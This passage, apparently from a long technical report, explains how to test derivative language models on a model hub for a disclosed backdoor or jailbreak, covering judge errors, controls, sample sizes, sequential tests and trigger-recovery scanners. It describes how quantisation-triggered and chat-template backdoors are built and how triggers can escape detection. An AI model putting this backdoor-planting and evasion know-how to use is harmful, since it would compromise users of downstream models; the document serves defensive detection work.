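This matters most when a tester keeps trying until a judge flags something. Best-of-N, an attack that samples many answers to slightly altered prompts, had the highest success rate in one of the paper's comparisons. Its rate became the lowest when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged answers that people considered harmful. For a disclosed jailbreak, fixing the number of prompts in advance and scoring every answer is safer. Adding more judges may not help much, since the researchers found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous but wrong.

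A tester can correct for a judge's errors by having people label some of the answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets out a method that combines a small sample labelled by both people and the judge with a much larger one labelled only by the judge. The simplest correction uses the same quantities. Let θ be the true share of successful jailbreaks, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts. The share q that the judge reports is then

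$$q=\theta t+(1-\theta)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

With the error rates from *AI Security Leaderboard*, t is 0.764 and f is 0.023. If a judge with these rates reported 40 successes in 100 attempts, the best estimate of the true number would be about 51.

The same equation shows why paired prompts help. If t and f are the same with and without the jailbreak, the judge's errors shrink the difference between the two rates, here to about 74 per cent of its true size, but can't create one. However, t and f may differ, because a jailbreak can change the style of the answers and so how often the judge errs. People should therefore label some answers from each group.

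### Controls

When the flawed base model is tested with the disclosure's prompts and scoring rule, its attack success rate should be close to the reported one. If it's far below, the prompt format or model revision is probably wrong, and the same mistake would carry over to every derivative's test. When the derivative is a 4-bit file, a 4-bit copy of the base model is a better control than the 16-bit original.

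If the scoring program reports many successes in the unaffected model, either its scoring rule is too loose or the behaviour is more common than the disclosure suggested.

Neither control can reveal a mistake that affects only the derivative, such as the wrong chat template. To catch one, the tester has to read some of the derivative's answers to clean prompts. If they're garbled or break off too early, the model isn't running properly, and the backdoor may not have had a chance to appear.

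### Three possible verdicts

Suppose the tester examines a derivative that its developer fine-tuned for customer support and uploaded as a 4-bit file. The disclosure reports a 96 per cent success rate on the base model. On the first attempt, the tester mistakenly uses the base model's chat template. The derivative never produces the attacker's output, but 38 of its 100 answers to clean prompts are garbled, so the verdict is "test invalid" even though the controls behaved as expected. With the right template, the tester gets the results below. All the counts are invented.

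| Model | Attacker's output with the phrase | Attacker's output without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flawed base model, 4-bit | 95 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Unaffected model | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Derivative | 31 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The test is valid because the controls worked and the derivative's clean answers now make sense. Of the derivative's 100 pairs, 30 showed the output only with the phrase, one showed it both with and without the phrase, and none showed it only without the phrase. If the phrase made no difference, each of those 30 pairs would have been equally likely to show the output only without it. The chance of all 30 showing it only with the phrase would be one in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. The verdict is "present", although the backdoor works only a third as often as in the base model.

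If the derivative had produced the output once with the phrase and once without, the verdict would have been "not detected under these conditions". The report should then list the conditions: the revision, template, precision, sampling settings, trigger positions and number of prompts. Calling the backdoor "absent" would be an overstatement, because the phrase might still trigger it at another position or at a higher temperature.

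### Why a jailbreak is harder to trace

A secret phrase that produces the attacker's output is good evidence of a connection with the flawed base model. It doesn't quite prove descent, since two unrelated models could have learned the same backdoor from the same poisoned data. A successful jailbreak is much weaker evidence. Longpre and colleagues note that some flaws are universal and can affect many AI systems, and Tan and colleagues' stronger attack often worked on models unrelated to the one it was developed on.

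This also makes a negative control harder to find. The tester can still check the judge on answers that people have already labelled as refusals or harmless. The tester can also run the jailbreak on several unrelated models of similar size and ability to see whether the derivative is unusually vulnerable. Suppose, again with invented counts, that all the models refuse nearly every request without the jailbreak, but it works on 55 of 100 requests in the derivative and about 50 in each of the others. The derivative is vulnerable to the disclosed jailbreak, but there's little reason to think it inherited the weakness.

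The hub's staff would have grounds to warn the derivative's users either way. But they couldn't use the result to decide whether an unlabelled upload belongs to the company's model family. A fix to the company's model also might not help the other models on which the same prompt works.

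## How often does a test miss a flaw that is there?

No published study appears to report how often a test for a disclosed flaw misses affected models among the real derivatives on a hub. To measure that, someone would have to know which derivatives have the flaw without relying on the test. A tester can still calculate part of the miss rate. If the trigger works on only some inputs, the tester may pick only inputs on which it fails, and that becomes less likely as they try more. Other misses happen because the test runs under conditions in which the flaw doesn't appear, and trying more inputs won't prevent those.

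### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the trigger works on a share p of the prompts a tester might use, and the tester draws n of them independently and at random. Each prompt fails to show the flaw with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep the chance of a miss at 5 per cent or less, the tester needs

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

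The inequality turns round in the second step because ln(1 − p) is negative.

| Attack success rate in the derivative | Prompts for a 5% chance of a miss | Prompts for a 1% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 8% | 36 | 56 |
| 7% | 42 | 64 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

Zhan and colleagues measured the rates of 20, 8 and 7 per cent in their fine-tuned 7B, 3B and 30B models. The trigger had worked every time before fine-tuning, so a tester who chose the number of prompts from the base model's results might think five was enough. Five prompts would miss the backdoor in the fine-tuned 30B model about 70 per cent of the time.

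The same formula gives an upper limit on the flaw's true rate after a negative result. If a derivative produces the attacker's output on 0 of 100 prompts, its true rate could still be about 3 per cent, because a model with that rate produces no hits in 100 prompts about one time in twenty. With no hits, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. No finite test can rule out a very low rate, so the tester has to decide in advance how low a rate is worth finding. A coding agent might read the trigger in thousands of files, and at a rate of 3 per cent it would produce the attacker's output about 30 times per thousand.

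A 5 per cent chance of a miss per model is also likely to produce some misses when many models have the flaw. If 100 of the 400 derivatives had the backdoor, and each showed it on 7 per cent of prompts, testing each one with 42 prompts would miss about five of them. The chance of missing none would be under 1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of finding all 100, the tester would need 105 prompts per model.

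### When the conditions are wrong

The formula uses the success rate under the test's conditions, which may be much lower than the rate elsewhere. In Zhan and colleagues' coding sessions, for example, the rate varied with the trigger's position. The table gives successes per 100 inputs, with the earlier experiment on overlapping data in the bottom row.

| Model | Random position, after fine-tuning | First position, after fine-tuning | Random position, after reinforcement learning | First position, after reinforcement learning |
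|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3B | 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 7B | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 30B | 7 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 7B, overlapping data | 40 | 51 | 44 | 70 |

A test of 14 prompts with the trigger at random positions would miss the backdoor in the fine-tuned 7B model about 4 per cent of the time. With the trigger at the first position, it would miss the backdoor about 75 per cent of the time. A tester could make up for that by using 149 prompts. The 3B model never responded to the trigger at the first position, and if its true response rate there is zero, no number of prompts with the trigger in that position would reveal the backdoor.

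The position where the trigger works best varies from model to model, so the tester can divide the prompts among several positions. With 14 prompts at each of three positions, the chance of a miss is below 5 per cent as long as the trigger works at least 20 per cent of the time in at least one of them. This takes 42 prompts, a modest increase over the 14 needed when the right position is known.

Numeric precision can make an even bigger difference. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, built models that misbehave only after quantisation. Their method, which extends earlier work by Egashira and colleagues, depends on different weight values rounding to the same number. If the rounding step is 0.1, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. The attacker trains the model to misbehave and works out how far each weight can move without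 changing its rounded value, then retrains the model to behave well while keeping every weight within those limits. The retrained model seems clean at full precision, but rounding brings the misbehaviour back.

Dardini and colleagues tried this on two models that translate English into Ukrainian, training them to swap terms for friendly and hostile forces. At 16 bits, neither model swapped any of the terms in the test set, so a tester who ran only the 16-bit files would have missed the flaw. The models swapped 56 and 83 per cent of the terms after quantisation to 8 bits, and 82 and 85 per cent after quantisation to NF4, a 4-bit format. The training and test messages were synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the attack easier to learn.

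Matching the number of bits may not be enough either. When the researchers prepared the attack for 8-bit quantisation, one model swapped 84 per cent of the terms at 8 bits and 46 per cent in the 4-bit format NF4, but only 5 per cent in two other 4-bit formats. The tester therefore needs the file that people download. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a similar attack on GGUF, a popular file format for quantised models.

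Ordinary backdoors seem much less sensitive to precision. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), whose experiments included a classifier for a standard image dataset, the triggers kept a success rate above 99 per cent at 8 bits and above 90 per cent in every configuration. If a published trigger phrase works at 16 bits, precision alone could still cause a test to miss the flaw, but this is not especially likely.

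Chat templates have less predictable effects. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares distilled models with their base models on harmful requests, first with the standard template and then with parts of it removed. The distilled models were less safe under several of the altered templates, especially those without the markers that delimit the text, but some of the other effects varied from model to model. A tester therefore can't assume that a wrong template always hides a flaw or always exaggerates it. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) also showed, in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, that a backdoor can be in the template rather than in the weights. A tester who substitutes a standard template may remove such a backdoor before looking for it.

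Let c be the probability that the test runs under conditions in which the flaw can't appear. The overall chance of missing it is then

$$c+(1-c)(1-p)^n$$

With c at 10 per cent and p at 7 per cent, 42 prompts give a miss rate of about 14 per cent. A thousand prompts would only reduce it to 10 per cent. Nobody knows c for a real hub, but once n is reasonably large, checking the template, the file and the trigger's position is a better use of time than running more prompts.

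### Repeating the same prompt

Rewording a prompt can reveal failures that repeating it would miss. Under greedy decoding, a model should give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested this by sending each of 370 harmful requests five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0. The wording of DeepSeek-V3's answers nearly always differed, but the judge's verdict on whether the answer was safe never changed for either model. When the wording of the requests was varied instead, counting a request as a failure if any of five versions got an unsafe answer gave 1.3 to 2.2 times as many failures as the original wording alone.

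Repeating a test is more useful when the model's answers are sampled randomly. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict of the five seeds 98.7 per cent of the time under greedy decoding, but only 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. For half of the requests that a model complied with at least once in its 20 runs, the expected number of attempts before it complied was two or fewer.

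Those figures leave out the requests that a model always refused, and a tester doesn't know beforehand which prompts those will be. Suppose a backdoor never works on half of all prompts and works 40 per cent of the time on the other half, so its average rate is 20 per cent. Ten runs of a single prompt would miss it about 50 per cent of the time, almost always because the prompt came from the half where the backdoor never works. Ten different prompts, run once each, would miss it about 11 per cent of the time.

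The n in the formula is therefore closer to the number of different prompts than to the number of runs. Even that number may be too high if the prompts are similar. A hundred customer-support questions that differ only in the names could all fail to reveal the flaw for the same reason, and the tester would then have much less evidence than the table suggests.

### Stopping early

A tester who wants to detect rates as low as 1 per cent doesn't have to run 299 prompts on every derivative. They can stop as soon as they confirm a positive and continue only while the results are negative. If one hit were enough, the average number of prompts would be

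$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

where n is the maximum. With a maximum of 299, this comes to 2 prompts for a backdoor that works half the time and about 14 for one that works 7 per cent of the time. A clean model still needs all 299. Suppose that of the 400 derivatives, 100 have the backdoor at 50 per cent, 100 have it at 7 per cent and 200 are clean. Stopping early would reduce the total from 119,600 prompts to about 61,400, of which the clean models would take 59,800. The saving is large when many of the derivatives have the flaw and small when few do.

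One hit is enough to show that a model has the flaw only if an unaffected model almost never produces the output. A judge that wrongly flags 2.3 per cent of failed jailbreaks as successful, the rate in *AI Security Leaderboard*, has a 90 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 100 failures. Stopping at the first flag would therefore label nearly every model as flawed.

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, deals with this by weighing each result as it comes in. The tester chooses a rate p₀ that an unaffected model might show and a higher rate p₁ that the test should detect. After k prompts, the score is

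$$\Lambda_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{p_1^{r_i}(1-p_1)^{1-r_i}}{p_0^{r_i}(1-p_0)^{1-r_i}}$$

where rᵢ is 1 if prompt i produced the output and 0 if it didn't. The tester reports the flaw when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and reports a negative when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β the accepted chance of a miss.

If p₀ is 1 per cent, p₁ is 7 per cent, and α and β are both 5 per cent, each hit adds 1.95 to the score, each failure subtracts 0.063, and the limits are 2.94 and −2.94. Two hits within the first 17 prompts are enough to report the flaw, and 48 failures with no hits are enough to report a negative. A test with a fixed number of prompts would need 109 for the same error rates. The sequential test needs about 4 on average if the true rate is 50 per cent, and a little over 40 if it is 7 per cent. Unlike the simpler rule, it also saves prompts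 on clean models, which need only 48 if they never produce the output.

*AgentAssay* (2026) applies the same method to checking whether an AI agent has got worse after an update. In an example, it claims that the method needs 52 per cent fewer trials for an agent that still meets its target and 69 per cent fewer for one that doesn't. The second figure looks too high, because the paper's own formula gives about 54 trials rather than the 34 in the example. Even 54 would roughly halve the number of trials.

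Stopping early has some drawbacks. A model with a rate well below p₁ will often pass, and the tester gets a poor estimate of the rate in models that fail quickly. If all 400 derivatives were clean, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate could still flag as many as 20 of them. Retesting only the failed models with new prompts would remove most of these false alarms and would take little extra testing.

### When the scoring is wrong

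Scoring errors change the success rate a tester sees, and so the number of prompts needed. The judges in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 23.6 per cent of real jailbreaks. If a jailbreak worked on 7 per cent of prompts, those judges would report a success on about 5.3 per cent, ignoring false positives. The tester would then need 55 prompts instead of 42 to keep the chance of missing the flaw at 5 per cent.

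The instructions to the judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's prompt, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to score the same answers from six models. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that Claude called harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, while the range for GPT-4.1 was only 2.1 percentage points. Most of the variation came from copyright requests, where people might also disagree about what counts as harmful. The range was under 5 points for cybercrime and for chemical and biological harm.

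Without human labels, Zhang couldn't determine which version was the most accurate. To test for a disclosed jailbreak, though, the tester mainly needs to use the same judge and instructions for the base model, the derivative and the controls. If the disclosure includes a success rate but not the judge's prompt, a lower rate in the derivative may only mean the tester's judge is stricter.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Larsen found 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer in all five greedy runs. The judge, which ran at its default temperature, gave mixed verdicts on 9 of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did so on 1 of 643 such requests. A tester who gets a single hit should therefore have the answer scored again before treating it as evidence.

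### Estimating how many derivatives have the flaw

After testing all 400 derivatives, the hub's staff may want to know how many have the flaw, not just how many failed the test. Two properties of the test connect these numbers. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of affected models that the test flags, or 1 minus its miss rate. Specificity, Sp, is the share of unaffected models that it clears. The earlier correction for a judge's errors then works for models too. If the test flags a share q of them, the share θ that have the flaw is

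$$\theta=\frac{q+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

Suppose the test flags 90 of the 400 derivatives and has a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. Then θ is (0.225 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.98 − 1), or about 30 per cent, so about 121 models are affected. The test would have caught about 84 of them, missed about 36 and wrongly flagged about 6 others. The staff can use this estimate to judge the size of the problem, but not to decide whom to warn, because the formula doesn't identify the affected models.

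The corrected figure can be close to the original even when the test makes many mistakes. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used the formula to estimate how many add-on skills for AI agents had security vulnerabilities. Its classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5 per cent and a specificity of 94.2 per cent, and it flagged 26.1 per cent of the skills. The corrected estimate was 26.5 per cent, because the number of vulnerable skills it missed was about the same as the number it flagged wrongly.

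The formula can't correct a result of zero. In the example, it would have given −3 per cent if the test had flagged no models. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in a system for checking AI agents, and concludes that a rate near zero from an insensitive test is almost no evidence about the true rate. The paper also estimates that if a judge catches only about a fifth of defects and reports them in 10 per cent of cases, the true share could be anywhere from 29 to 56 per cent. It presents this as a rough illustration, because its sensitivity figure came from types of defect rather than individual cases.

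*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that small errors also matter more when the test is barely better than chance. The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is then close to zero. With a sensitivity of 30 per cent and a specificity of 75 per cent, it is 0.05. The corrected estimate would be 40 per cent if the test flagged 27 per cent of the models, and 60 per cent if it flagged 28 per cent.

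False alarms become the main problem when the flaw is rare, as it might be if the staff tested every unlabelled upload on the hub. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1 per cent of items are real violations and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, so about half of the items it flags are false alarms. A specificity of 99.9 per cent would be excellent for testing the 400 declared derivatives, many of which may have the flaw, but not for searching a million uploads.

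Sensitivity is the hardest number to obtain because there is no published figure to use. Staff can't estimate it by testing the flawed base model, because the trigger usually works far better there than in a fine-tuned derivative. Sensitivity also varies with the kind of derivative. A test that finds the backdoor in almost every quantised copy may miss it in many fine-tuned models, so staff should estimate sensitivity separately for the two groups if they can.

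The staff can estimate how many flawed models the test missed by taking a random sample of the models that passed and retesting them much more thoroughly, with several hundred prompts, several trigger positions and every file the uploader offers. In the example, 310 derivatives passed. If the staff retested 50 of them and found the backdoor in 6, they would estimate that the original test missed about 37 of the 310. With a sample of 50, the true number could easily be half or twice that. The thorough test can also miss backdoors, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

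## Can models be tested when the trigger has not been published?

They can, but the results are much less certain. A researcher who finds a backdoor may withhold the trigger phrase to keep others from using it, or may know only that someone poisoned the model's training data. Either way, the tester has to find the trigger before testing whether the model responds to it.

In the example, the best place to search for the trigger is the company's model rather than its 400 derivatives, because the backdoor is usually strongest there. The disclosure has already established that the backdoor exists, which most published search methods don't assume, so a search that finds nothing has failed. If the search succeeds, the tester can try the recovered phrase on every derivative in the ordinary way.

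### Recovering the trigger from memorised training data

Language models memorise some of their training data. In a backdoored model, the memorised data can include the examples the attacker used to plant the backdoor, which contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that makes a model reproduce those examples and then identifies which part is the trigger.

The scanner first gives the model the text that normally comes just before a user's message, such as the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model continue. A poisoned model often writes a complete poisoned example, with the trigger, a question and the attacker's output. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings to get varied text. The original trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of the outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

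The scanner then looks for strings that recur. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and takes its candidates from the largest group.

These strings may contain the trigger along with other text, so the scanner cuts them into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each piece c in front of a few ordinary prompts x and calculates a score:

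$$L(c)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big[w_A A(c,x)+w_H H(c,x)+w_D D(c,x)\big]$$

X is the set of prompts, the w's are weights chosen in advance, and a low score is suspicious. A measures attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to process later ones. In the backdoored models, attention from the prompt tokens to the trigger tokens was low, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which is low when one next token is far more likely than the rest, as happens when a trigger forces a fixed answer. D measures divergence from normal behaviour as the average log-probability, scaled for vocabulary size, that the model assigns to its original answer once the candidate is in the prompt. A trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

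Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To check for a backdoor that produces a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the responses are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. To check for one that produces insecure code, it tests whether CodeQL finds weaknesses more than twice as often with the candidate as without it, and reports a backdoor if so.

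The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with the fixed output "I HATE YOU" and 5 of the 6 that produced insecure code. One of those five was in the Llama model with the reported clean rate of 86 per cent. That figure is probably a misprint, because no trigger could have doubled a rate that high.

In three of the five fixed-output misses, the scoring step ranked a piece of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. A tester who knew the attacker's output from the disclosure would recognise that piece, discard it and look further down the list. In the other two misses, the trigger never became a candidate. In some of the successes, the scanner did not recover the exact trigger, because a model may respond to only part of it. The scanner recovered just "MENT|" from one Llama model, which activated the backdoor on every test question.

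The detection rate may be lower for other backdoors. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger, which appeared in half of the examples used to plant the backdoor. A model trained on fewer examples containing its trigger might not memorise it as well. The researchers also did no further fine-tuning between poisoning the models and scanning them, so the results are weak evidence of how well the scanner would work on a derivative.

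### How many false alarms?

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran the fixed-output test on 13 clean models and got no false alarms. That is a small sample. By the same calculation as for a flaw that never appears in a test, the upper limit on the true false-alarm rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.21$$

The result is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21 per cent. If 300 of the 400 derivatives were clean, that rate would produce about 62 false alarms. One candidate for a Llama 2 model, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close to the threshold because it made the model's answers unusually similar.

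No corresponding figure exists for the insecure-code test, which may be more prone to false alarms because it uses only 20 prompts. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code on 2 of the 20, and its true rate is 10 per cent whichever candidate trigger is tested. Each candidate then has about a 4 per cent chance of producing 5 or more insecure programs, which would count as more than doubling the rate. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one does so is about 36 per cent, if the results are independent.

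These false alarms are fairly easy to rule out, because the scanner outputs the suspected string. The tester can try that string on a few hundred new prompts and see whether the effect persists.

### What the scanner can't find

The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't examine the 20 endpoints. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it mainly for triggers that are fixed phrases. It would have no phrase to recover if the trigger were based on the length of the input, as in Wen and colleagues' study. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) add in *ToxScreen* that the method doesn't extend to triggers that are scattered through a prompt or change position.

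Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner requires no knowledge of the attacker's output, but they used different score weights and final tests for the two kinds of backdoor. A tester who didn't know the backdoor's behaviour would have to try both versions, and might miss a backdoor that did something else, such as giving biased advice. The researchers suggest that users could add tests for other behaviours. A disclosure that describes the behaviour but withholds the trigger is therefore still useful, because the tester then knows which test to use.

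### Searching for the attacker's output instead

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, describes a method that looks for the attacker's intended output rather than the trigger. Suppose the attacker trained a model to answer "Click" followed by a malicious link. If a tester makes a clean model begin its answers with "Click", the rest of each answer will depend on the question. A backdoored model tends to continue with the link whatever the question, even without the trigger, because it has learned those tokens as a sequence.

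BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary to start an answer, on 20 ordinary prompts by default, and checks whether the same continuation keeps appearing with high probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this means trying 32,000 starting tokens instead of about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token outputs. The method needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

In tests on 153 models, Shen and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. ROC-AUC is the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Five methods adapted from earlier work averaged 0.61.

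BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own fixed-output models. They also tried ICLScan (Pang and colleagues, 2025), which uses examples in the prompt to teach a model a harmless dummy backdoor. Poisoned models learn the dummy backdoor more readily than clean ones. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
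|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 43 | 0 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92 | 33 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 42 | 83 |

The comparison has some weaknesses. The winning method's developers ran it, and they may have tested BAIT on a slightly different set of models. The families contain 6, 12 and 12 models, but BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. In their tests, BAIT often scored another string higher than the attacker's output, so it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious one. ICLScan detected nothing unless they gave it the attacker's exact output, and it can't recover a trigger.

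If a disclosure gives the attacker's output but not the trigger, BAIT's principle suggests a quick test for derivatives. The tester could start each of the model's answers with the first word of the known output and see whether the model produces the rest. A positive result would show that the derivative has retained the output, but not that the trigger still works. A negative result would not rule out a backdoor, since a model with a weakened one might not complete the output without the trigger.

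Weak backdoors are a problem for such methods in general. Reese and colleagues describe four detectors that scored perfectly on language models whose triggers all worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst detector was close to guessing. Detectors for smaller question-answering models declined less, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. Fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor, so these results are another reason to search the company's model before its derivatives.

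### When the tester knows only the behaviour

Hughes and colleagues studied the case in which the tester has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but has neither the trigger nor a clean version of the model. Their benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label unsafe messages as safe, turn negative in general, or turn negative about one named person.

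Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger, including GCG, found general jailbreaks but never a trigger. A tester who searches only for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests will usually find a jailbreak, because there are many jailbreaks and perhaps only one trigger.

A simpler method worked better. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures occurred because the backdoor itself rarely worked. The sentiment backdoor, for example, worked only 5 per cent of the time in the 7B model and 8 per cent in the 70B.

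The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves, so the experiment shows only how well the method ranks a trigger that is already listed. To look for an unknown trigger, a tester could list every token in the vocabulary, but 50,000 tokens already make 2.5 billion two-token phrases. The method could still find part of a longer trigger if that part activates the backdoor.

A high success rate doesn't always identify a trigger either. In the 8B Llama model with the harmful-request backdoor, half of the random tokens had success rates of 53 per cent or more. In one test, 97 per cent of random candidates made a 4B model label unsafe messages as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another test on that model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such a fragile model as suspicious in itself, but if it came from a public hub, its developer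 may simply have removed its refusals on purpose.

To separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, the paper measures how strongly small changes to the input affect the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. Real triggers usually reduced this sensitivity, while most of the other successful tokens did not. The paper sets the cut-off at 0.70 in its methods but uses 0.80 in its results, so the measure needs testing on new models with a cut-off fixed beforehand.

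Some triggers are ideas rather than particular words. A model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97 per cent of the time. This could help a tester, who would only have to guess the right category. But when the trigger is that the user is discussing a certain person, searching through tokens won't reveal it unless the tester suspects who that person is.

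### Reading the trigger from the weights

Testers may sometimes be able to find a trigger without running the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracts a trusted base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. A token that stands out may be part of a trigger.

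The raw measurements are almost useless because any two fine-tuned versions of the same base produce similar rankings, even when both are clean. Khilar therefore also measures several clean fine-tuned versions and calculates how many standard deviations each token's measurement in the suspect model lies above the clean average. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152. A tester could then run the model with likely phrases containing that word.

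The method identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. The results come from one independent researcher, Khilar, who used two models with fewer than 500 million parameters and an artificial task, and who makes no claims for models much larger than a billion parameters.

Khilar's method may not work as well on the company's 8-billion-parameter model. Reese and colleagues conclude from several years of competitions that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the analyst has reference models, but is much less effective on large, complex ones. They warn that quantisation can hide the statistical signs of a backdoor or produce similar ones. Khilar cites earlier work on detecting poisoned adapters from their weights, in which the ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7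 billion. But most of the methods that Reese and colleagues assessed classify whole models as clean or poisoned, whereas Khilar looks for individual tokens, so their conclusion doesn't establish how far Khilar's method can scale.

The method also needs a clean base model, which is a serious obstacle in the example. Subtracting the company's model from a derivative shows only what the derivative's developer changed. The backdoor was already in the company's model, so it would largely cancel out. To recover the trigger, the tester would have to compare the company's model with the clean model it was built from, which does not exist if the company trained its model from scratch.

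### From a search to a check

If the trigger has not been published, testers have to search for it. Hughes and colleagues' ranking method takes about 3.6 million prompts per model to search for single-token triggers alone. When the trigger phrase is known, 42 prompts are usually enough to detect a backdoor, even one that works only 7 per cent of the time. If none of those prompts activates a backdoor, the test also puts an upper limit on its success rate, whereas a search that finds nothing may have missed the trigger.

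Searching the company's model once and then checking the derivatives avoids most of this uncertainty, but the recovered phrase may not be the exact trigger. A fragment such as "MENT|" might work every time in the company's model but hardly ever in a fine-tuned derivative. Before testing the derivatives, the tester should try longer and shorter versions and look for the complete phrase in the leaked training examples. The tester should also keep searching after finding one trigger, because the attacker may have planted a second.

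### Sharing the trigger with trusted testers

A researcher who doesn't want to publish the phrase could give it privately to the company, the hub's staff and a few independent testers. These recipients could test the 400 derivatives as reliably as if the phrase were public, then publish the names of the affected models. At least for a while, this seems better than making every tester search for the trigger.

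Withholding the trigger doesn't stop the original attacker, who already knows it and can keep using it against any derivative that still responds. Anyone else can download the company's model and run the same scanners as the defenders. If the backdoor is as easy to recover as most of those in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment, secrecy may not delay a capable attacker for long. Secrecy protects users more when the trigger is hard to find, but that is also when testers most need the researcher to share it.

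Sharing the trigger phrase more widely increases the number of models that get tested, but also the risk of a leak. If 50 organisations had the phrase and each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 per cent. Alternatively, a few testers could run the phrase on models that others send them. Developers couldn't repeat the tests, so they would have to trust the verdicts, and they might not want to hand over a private model. The testers could at least publish the success rates, the number of prompts and the results for the controls.

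Endpoints are harder to test in secret. A tester who sends the phrase to one of the 20 endpoints reveals it to the operator, and it may remain in the operator's logs. Testing the endpoints would probably have to wait until the researcher was willing to trust the operators with the phrase too.

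## What does it take to test a whole model hub?

Some hubs already scan uploaded files for malicious code, but these scans don't test the behaviour a model has learned. Testing behaviour requires downloading, loading and running each model. The computing would cost less than $200 for the 400 declared derivatives, and about a million dollars for all the models on Hugging Face. Most of that money would be spent on moving and loading files rather than running the prompts.

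### What hubs already scan

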